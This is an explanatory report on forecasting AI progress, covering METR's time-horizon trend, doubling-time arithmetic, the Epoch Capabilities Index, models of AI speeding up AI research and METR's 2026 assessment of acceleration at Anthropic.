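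Other evidence comes from beyond that limit. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. METR's 20 November update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

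The doubling time seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) redid the analysis, treating human task times as uncertain rather than exact. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

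### From hours to months and years

The time a steady trend needs to reach a target is:

time needed = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts doublings. It takes three doublings to multiply something by eight, for instance, so log2(8) is 3. Starting from 16 hours, the formula gives:

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 120 days each | At 210 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
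| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 118 days | 159 days | 278 days |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 301 days | 406 days | 710 days |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |

If the horizon doubles every 120 days from March 2026, it reaches one month in the spring of 2027 and one year in the middle of 2028. At the older pace of 210 days, it reaches those lengths in early 2028 and the spring of 2030. Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and expected the month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

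The horizon could reach any of these targets through a long enough run of incremental improvements, without a jump. If it doubled every 120 days, a company that released a model every two months would extend it by about 41% each time, and fourteen such releases would take it from 16 hours to a working year. None of them would need to look remarkable. For example, METR accurately described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model of November 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as an incremental, on-trend improvement on GPT-5.

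An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of target. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours, every date at the 120-day pace would be 1.2 doublings, or about five months, later. Changing the target from a working month to a working year adds more than a year at that pace, and nobody knows which of them, if either, would be enough to automate AI research, let alone transform the economy.

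The doubling time also matters because chips and money are expected to become harder to get around 2030. With a doubling time of 120 days, models would reach the year-long horizon well before then, but with 210 days they would reach it just as growth in computing power may be slowing. The last doublings could then take much longer than the formula predicts.

### Why a low score can hide steady gains

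The curve that METR fits also explains how fast progress can look like no progress. Suppose a benchmark contains only 16-hour tasks, and a model's horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles steadily. With β at 0.86, its scores would be:

| Model's 50% horizon | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 2 hours | 14% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 36% |
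| 16 hours | 50% |

At 120 days per doubling, the score rises by 11 percentage points in the first year and 36 in the second, though the model improves at the same rate throughout. After the first year, the model still fails six times out of seven, so a reasonable person might conclude that such work is far beyond it.

Progress can be even harder to see when work is only marked pass or fail. In its November update, METR rated the newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests of AI, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have shown no progress, because METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

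*How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR's chart because assuming this kind of curve makes a steady rise in accuracy almost automatically produce an exponential rise in horizon. This is true, because the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so equal gains in ability appear as equal multiples of task length. The exponential growth is only meaningful if going from one hour to ten is about as hard for an AI as going from ten to a hundred.

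METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty is partly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

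This easy stretch could explain part of the apparent acceleration of 2024. On the January 2026 task set, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February. But the fast growth continued above the easy stretch. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, an increase of 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days.

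### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a check on the trend that doesn't rely on how long tasks take people. Epoch fits a similar S-shaped curve to scores from many benchmarks. The fit gives each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model's expected score depends on the difference between the two. When they are equal, the model should score about 50%. Each benchmark also has its own steepness, which works like β in METR's curve.

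This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, since the old ones are too easy for the newer model and the new ones too hard for GPT-4, but models from the years between link them. The drawback is that fourteen points on the index doesn't translate into a number of hours or a share of anyone's job, so the index can show that progress has changed pace but not what AI can now do.

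The index began rising faster around September 2024, going from about 6 points a year to about 14. People disagreed about whether this was a new pace or a single gain from teaching models to reason before answering. A single gain would leave the index permanently higher but growing at the old 6 points a year. The two were hard to tell apart in 2025, because a line fitted to a one-time jump and the months just after it is also steep.

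Even if the faster pace was real, reinforcement learning could not keep growing faster than the rest of training, which is why Kokotajlo had expected a slowdown. For the same reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of threefold.

By late 2026 the single-gain explanation had become hard to defend. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year now draws on two years of models, for a total gain of 28 points. The old pace would account for only 12 of those, and the other 16 would be a very large jump from one new method. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The slowdown expected for 2027 could still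 come.

### Growth that levels off or steepens

No quantity keeps doubling forever. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so a good exponential fit so far is little help in predicting where growth will start to level off. METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because, until growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

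Growth could also become faster than exponential, because each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. A person who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one, since both need the same main skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extends this argument by comparing AIs with people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no task length at which people overtake it, and its horizon measured against them becomes infinite. The essay suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that point, but notes that estimates of how quickly success rates fall are noisy and that METR's human testers may have lacked the incentive to persevere. When METR compared growth curves using models released up to March 2025, exponential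 growth fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

The shape of the curve affects distant targets more than near ones. Take a first doubling of 120 days from 16 hours, and let each later one be 10% shorter or 10% longer than the one before:

| | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 360 days | 406 days | 457 days |
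| Working year | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |

A forecaster can say something useful about when AI will be able to do month-long tasks without knowing whether the trend will speed up or slow down, but a forecast for year-long tasks depends heavily on which of these happens.

### Tidy tasks and strangers to the code

METR's human testers were skilled, but they were new to the projects they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI performance matched the prediction based on the contractors' times and was worse than the prediction based on the maintainers' times. If that ratio holds in general, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to roughly one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

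In the formula, that adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about nine to sixteen months at the 120-day pace. This delays the dates without changing the trend. The estimate may overstate the delay, since companies can give an AI much more background than METR gave its contractors.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and hardly any involve other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. METR later found that AI work looks considerably worse when people judge all of it than when a program tests it.

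The biggest gap so far is between the horizons that forecasters inferred from Epoch's index and the figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about real work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The best model available from any developer on 1 September had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

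This is a serious challenge to reading a time horizon as a measure of useful work, though some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. METR had measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% reliability. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken three doublings in about half a year, or one about every 60 days, compared with the 89-day doubling time METR found for the period since 2024. So the inferred horizons may be too long.

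The internal figures may also be too short, because some real tasks are impossible or badly described. Suppose a model fails 15% of its tasks for reasons unrelated to length. To succeed at 80% overall, it must succeed at 94% of the others. With β at 0.86, its 80% horizon is then 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon on well-formed tasks, instead of five times shorter. If it fails 20% for such reasons, it has no 80% horizon. Naam considers the objection about impossible tasks, which could plausibly explain much of a 33-fold gap.

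A constant gap of 33 times would delay the dates by five doublings, or about 20 months at the 120-day pace. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued for another year, it would weaken the case for short timelines much more than the gap does, because it would mean the benchmarks had the wrong doubling time for real work. Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish that. Employees may also hand over harder work as their tools improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

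### How reliable an AI has to be

Most jobs require succeeding more than half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 5.8 doublings short of a working month, compared with 3.4 for its 50% horizon. At 120 days per doubling, 5.8 doublings take almost two years. The two horizons grow at about the same rate, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

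Nobody has measured the trend at very high reliability. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones would ruin the result. Estimates of the 99% horizon therefore depend on the assumed curve. On METR's curve, with β at 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of under five minutes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord explored a simpler idea, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. On that assumption, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 14 minutes for the same model.

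Retrying a task helps less than it would if attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying could raise its success rate from a half to about two-thirds at most, and someone would still have to recognise the successful attempt.

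That pattern also has an advantage. If an AI always succeeds at some kinds of task and always fails at others, its users can learn which are which and rely on it for the first kind. A company can then use an AI that falls short of 99% reliability on a random month-long project, as long as it can divide a project into pieces the AI handles well, check the results with little effort, and leave the rest to people. This is much easier in some kinds of work than in others, which is one reason an AI with the same time horizon can be very useful to a programmer and nearly useless to a manager.

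### Ord's argument about thinking time

Ord has also argued that the recent trend was too expensive to last, because much of reasoning models' improvement came from thinking for longer rather than from better training. If each further gain needed ten times as much thinking, a task that cost ten cents would cost $100 after three gains, and paying a person to do it would soon be cheaper.

He did not expect reinforcement learning to make up the difference, because it teaches a model so little per unit of computing power. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, while a model practising a long task may write many thousands of words and then learn only whether the result was right. This comparison is the basis for his estimate that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient. It also implies that training should become less efficient as tasks get longer, and tasks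 must get longer for the trend in time horizons to continue.

The later evidence on cost mostly counts against him. Redwood Research's analysis of costs on METR's tasks suggests that spending on thinking rose only as fast as the value of the work. Models have also improved at solving problems without thinking at length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems without letting it write out its reasoning. The model got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. Extra thinking time can't explain that gain. A company can also train its next model on the last one's best long attempts, so that the new model reaches the same answers with less thinking.

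His point about feedback has held up better. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue than to mathematics or code, because the results may take months to appear and people may still disagree about whether they were good. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have to extrapolate from coding for some time.

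## How automated AI research could speed up a steady trend

A trend keeps a constant doubling time only as long as the factors driving it keep growing at their usual rates. AI companies now use their own models for research, and if those models do a growing share of the work, each improvement in AI will help to produce the next one. After a long run at an ordinary pace, progress could then become much faster. The arithmetic for estimating whether this would happen, and how soon outsiders would notice, is fairly simple, but it depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well.

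### The feedback loop

AI helps researchers write code, run experiments and analyse the results. When this makes them faster, they find better algorithms sooner. "Algorithms" here means every choice about how to build and train a model except how much computing power to use. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, and that model helps researchers more than the last one did.

AI help affects the ingredients of progress differently:

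| Ingredient | What it is | Effect of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Thinking of ideas, writing code, interpreting results | Rises directly |
| Experiment compute | Chips that test new ideas | None, unless the company buys chips or takes them from other uses |
| Algorithms | Methods that get more ability out of the same chips | Improve faster if labour or experiments increase |
| Training compute | Chips that train the company's main models | None, with the same exception |

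Better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power has the same effect as using three times as many chips, which is why Anthropic has sometimes called such advances "compute multipliers". Many forecasters predict how capable a model will be from its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.

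The loop has a delay because a better algorithm usually has to be used in a new training run before it produces a better model. Lifland and colleagues added this step to their forecasting model in August 2026, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts.

### Why doubling the pace may take a tenfold speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR, later explained why researchers have to speed up far more than overall progress does.

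If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply the whole gain. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

overall pace = (1 − s) + s × a

Here s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and a is how many times faster algorithms improve than before. For the overall pace to double, a must be 3 if s is one half, or 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra's estimate for a is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because both the size of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

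Labour is also only part of what goes into better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

a = √(labour uplift × extra experiment compute)

Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, while doubling only one multiplies it by 1.41. If experiment compute grows no faster than it would have anyway, multiplying the pace by a requires a labour uplift of a², so two to three times the old pace requires an uplift of 4 to 9.

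Ideas also become harder to find, and a faster company uses up the easy ones sooner. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, a company must double its research effort every year to keep making one doubling a year, and quadruple it every year to keep making two. If hiring and new chips still only double the effort each year, AI has to supply another factor of two each year just to hold the faster pace.

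Anthropic had already been moving faster for some months, so Cotra raised the estimate to about 10, while accepting that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Staff at the company informally estimated their uplift at about 12. Their estimate is modest support at best, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they can think, read and type ten times as fast. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would speed up work less, because ten people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in order. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

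The required uplift also depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments. Greenblatt's proposed version of the formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the initial uplift needed from about 7 to about 6 if algorithms supply 60% of progress. Using the same exponent, Kwa (2026) found that an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace of AI research and development. This figure is lower mostly because the calculation has no separate term for training compute. A claim that AI has "doubled progress" can therefore imply very different uplifts for researchers, depending on whether it refers to research or to the resulting models.

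### What outsiders would see

The same formulas can also give the overall pace of progress for a given labour uplift. The table below assumes that algorithms supply 60% of progress and that experiment compute grows as before. It takes the pace without AI help to be 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a 120-day doubling time for time horizons, and assumes that both measures respond to effective compute as they have in the past.

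| Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Epoch's index, points a year | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1 | 1 | 14 | 120 days |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 17.5 | 96 days |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 22 | 75 days |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 32 | 52 days |

If AI tools let a company's researchers do twice as much work each day, their jobs would be transformed, but the company's models would gain only 3.5 extra points on the index over a year, slightly more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Over four months the extra gain would be just over one point, and individual models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can differ from the trend line by more than that. An outsider would probably need at least a year of releases to distinguish this company from one whose AI tools did not speed up research.

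Even a very large increase in one part of the work produces a much smaller increase in the overall pace. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa estimated that this made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. On the assumptions in the table, that would raise the overall pace by about 35%.

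Companies also keep their best models to themselves for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged trend. The acceleration became clear once the chart included internal models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, which is the feedback loop.)

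So a year of ordinary public progress is weak evidence about whether the loop has started. Progress would look much the same whether AI had doubled researchers' speed or had no effect on it. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 for a small uplift, and ordinary progress is substantial evidence only against a large one.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model around this loop. The model covers the automation of coding, then of research judgement, and then what happens after AI can do all AI research without people.

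The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The group first used time horizons to estimate when it would arrive, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would need. Since August 2026 the group has preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median at the time was six months earlier than that because he combined several methods.

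As coding speeds up, a company can soon write the code for far more experiments than it has the chips to run, so its progress depends more and more on choosing the right ones. In the model, this skill is called research taste, and it covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This stage is short if AI already has fairly good research taste when coding is automated, or if its taste is improving quickly by then. In Greenblatt's tests in early 2026, agents were bad at choosing between ideas, which suggests that their research taste still needed to improve.

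The model's last stage runs from automated research to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In some simulations this stage takes months, while in others the acceleration dies away and further progress depends on more computing power. In December 2025, after adjusting the model's results by hand, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

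The model's forecasts were wrong well before the last stage. The group calculated from METR's findings that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the model's probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The group considered several explanations without settling on one. A model that underestimated the early acceleration by this much could also be badly wrong about the later stages, in either direction.

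### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI has taken over AI research and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, has studied whether this could happen through better software alone, with the number of chips held fixed. The answer depends mainly on a quantity called r:

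r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Each doubling of research inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency r times, so efficiency quadruples if r is 2 and less than doubles if r is below 1.

Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency provides roughly twice as much research work from the same chips. The next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much work. The table shows three cases, with an invented four months for the first doubling:

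| r | Work needed for each new doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 13 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | about 8 years |

Ten doublings, which make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take just over a year or about eight years depending on r, even though all three cases start at the same speed. A fairly small error in r can therefore change the forecast from a loop that accelerates to one that fades.

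The AI Futures Model applies a similar condition to research judgement. If better judgement increases the value of each experiment faster than ideas become harder to find, progress accelerates without more chips. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, the typical simulation didn't meet this condition, and each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they got faster at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growth in computing power, so progress can remain fast even when better judgement alone isn't enough to accelerate it.

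In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden considered three quantities besides r: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit, and how much is lost when many AIs work in parallel. Even with r well above 1, an explosion could be small if current algorithms were already close to that limit.

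In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson split the loop into links and assessed each using the evidence from Anthropic. The link from better AI to more research labour looked much stronger than he had thought, because labour had grown a lot while AI capabilities rose by only about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The link from research effort back to better AI looked only somewhat stronger, because METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. He learned least about the link between these two, from more labour to more total research effort, which a shortage of compute for experiments would weaken. He thought an explosion was more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

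Davidson also pointed out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up still has to explain it. Unless hiring or experiment compute had surged, progress must have become easier than people thought, which would also make an explosion more likely.

### A shortage of chips for experiments

The square root in Cotra's formula implies that enough extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. A hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast with no extra chips. This may not hold if some experiments need a fixed amount of computing power and nobody can predict their results without running them. In that case, extra researchers would eventually have to wait for computing power.

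A limit of this kind would strongly affect the overall pace of progress. Suppose that with a given supply of chips, algorithms can't improve at more than twice their old pace, however much labour a company has. If algorithms supply 60% of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, overall progress can't exceed 1.6 times its old pace. With a limit of five times the old pace for algorithms, overall progress could reach 3.4 times its old pace.

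Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the strictest version of the objection, which holds that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. Davidson thinks it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and nothing observed so far tests that.

There is also a dispute about how much of the speed-up came from labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling the chips as well makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra R&D compute is included. If so, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, because software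 improvements don't produce chips. A company can move chips from other uses into experiments only until it has none left to move, and growth in the total supply may slow around 2030.

Companies could partly get round the shortage of chips. AI with better judgement would run fewer useless experiments, and Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards kinds of research that need fewer chips. Both are plausible, but they depend on AI becoming good at the work where its progress is hardest to measure.

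### Work that AI cannot yet do

Another objection is that labour uplift will be limited. If AI did four-fifths of a researcher's work instantly but gave no help with the rest, the researcher could work at most five times as fast. On the assumptions used above, overall progress would then speed up by a factor of less than 1.75. A tenfold uplift would require AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work.

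The remaining tenth could take a long time to automate. It may include the judgement that Greenblatt found models lack, and the messy real-world work on which models do far worse than on benchmarks, by Naam's figures. If so, a forecast that extends the coding trend to all research would be wrong even if the coding trend continued as expected.

Kwa's analysis contains a partial reply. If researchers spend half their time coding and must keep code and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double their output of both. Since Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, its researchers must have found uses for extra code beyond keeping up with their other work. More code can replace some thinking, as when it is easier to try ten versions of an idea than to work out which is best.

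But the reply depends on the extra code being useful. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people produce programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for long-running AI agents and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. If the code was 1.8 times as long for the same function, his estimate of researcher uplift falls to about 2. He also assumed that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may just enjoy writing code with AI.

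AI's progress in mathematics has persuaded some people that this ceiling won't last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) described moving within three months from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030, partly after watching AI in fields where results are easy to check and considering what that implied for AI research. The analogy is good for parts of AI research such as making a program run faster, but weaker for choosing a research direction, which is slow and expensive to check.

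### Ideas that become harder to find

With diminishing returns, a speed-up doesn't last by itself. If AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, researchers would use up the easier ideas and their progress would drift back towards its old rate, though the algorithms would stay better than they would have been. The model behind *AI 2027* implicitly assumed that algorithms would instead improve twice as fast for ever. Labour uplift has to keep growing for the faster pace to continue, and for an explosion it has to grow faster than the difficulty of new ideas. The objection is therefore to the assumption that r is above 1.

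Past measurements may overstate r because some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers the method and then uses a thousand times as much training compute, the method seems to have contributed a fourfold gain. Most of that gain came from the extra compute, which wouldn't be available during an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

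Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training compute has grown much. In another invented example, a company trains a model on three times the previous year's compute and finds its new algorithms 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the previous year's scale, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient. Using the lower figure reduces the measured growth rate, and so r, by about a quarter. The correction would change little if r had seemed to be 2, but it would take an r of 1.2 below the threshold. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the matter.

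### AI help that only offsets harder problems

The calculations above assume that the old trend would have continued without AI, but it might have slowed. Suppose that algorithmic progress would have fallen to half its old pace because the remaining problems were harder, reducing the overall pace from 1 to 0.7. If AI made researchers four times as productive, it would double the pace of algorithmic progress and bring the overall pace back to 1. Models would then improve no faster than before, despite the large uplift from AI.

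AI labour could become another input that companies need in ever larger amounts to stay on the same trend. This would fit the history of steady trends fairly well, since AI companies have hired more people and bought more chips every year, and for long periods this produced only steady growth. In that case, a survey showing large gains for researchers would not be a reason to expect faster progress.

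If AI only made up for problems getting harder, though, overall progress wouldn't have sped up. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence that progress did speed up, at least in the year of the doubling. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because the problems will keep getting harder and AI's contribution may not keep up.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an earlier talk by Davidson, considered three obstacles (diminishing returns, the need to train new models from scratch and the cost of experiments) and found none of them decisive. That seems right for each one alone, but they can add up. A company facing moderate versions of all three might get a useful speed-up that never turns into an explosion.

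### How much short timelines depend on the loop

Timelines can be short without explosive progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) extrapolated the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and found that a Superhuman AI Researcher would still probably arrive by the end of 2027. They all now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

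Even steady progress depends partly on AI speeding up AI research. If AI has caused much of the recent speed-up and ideas are becoming harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. Bottlenecks from experiments and unautomated work could therefore delay the automation of research, as well as weaken any speed-up that follows it.

Davidson expects that if AI took over research, progress would be much faster than today, even if it didn't accelerate further. Transformative AI could therefore arrive sooner than the old trend implies, even if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research faded.

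The remaining disagreement is large but not extreme. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compared the views of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who is more sceptical of fast automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

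## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Kokotajlo and Erdil would disagree less if someone could measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR made the most thorough attempt so far, at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI writes most of the code at both companies.

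### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

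The data covered models that Anthropic had not released, which gave METR a more recent picture than any outsider had. For a model that never came out, METR used the date when most employees could start working with it (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But METR worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

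METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

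METR disclosed some other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also said it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see, though none of these weaknesses suggests that the estimate is wrong.

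### How solid the doubling is

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which only accounts for error in each model's score. The size of a point on the index also depends on assumptions about how much harder some tasks are than others. When METR varied those assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The newest models are the hardest to place on the index because they get nearly full marks on many benchmarks.

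The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. METR's other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also rather slow, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

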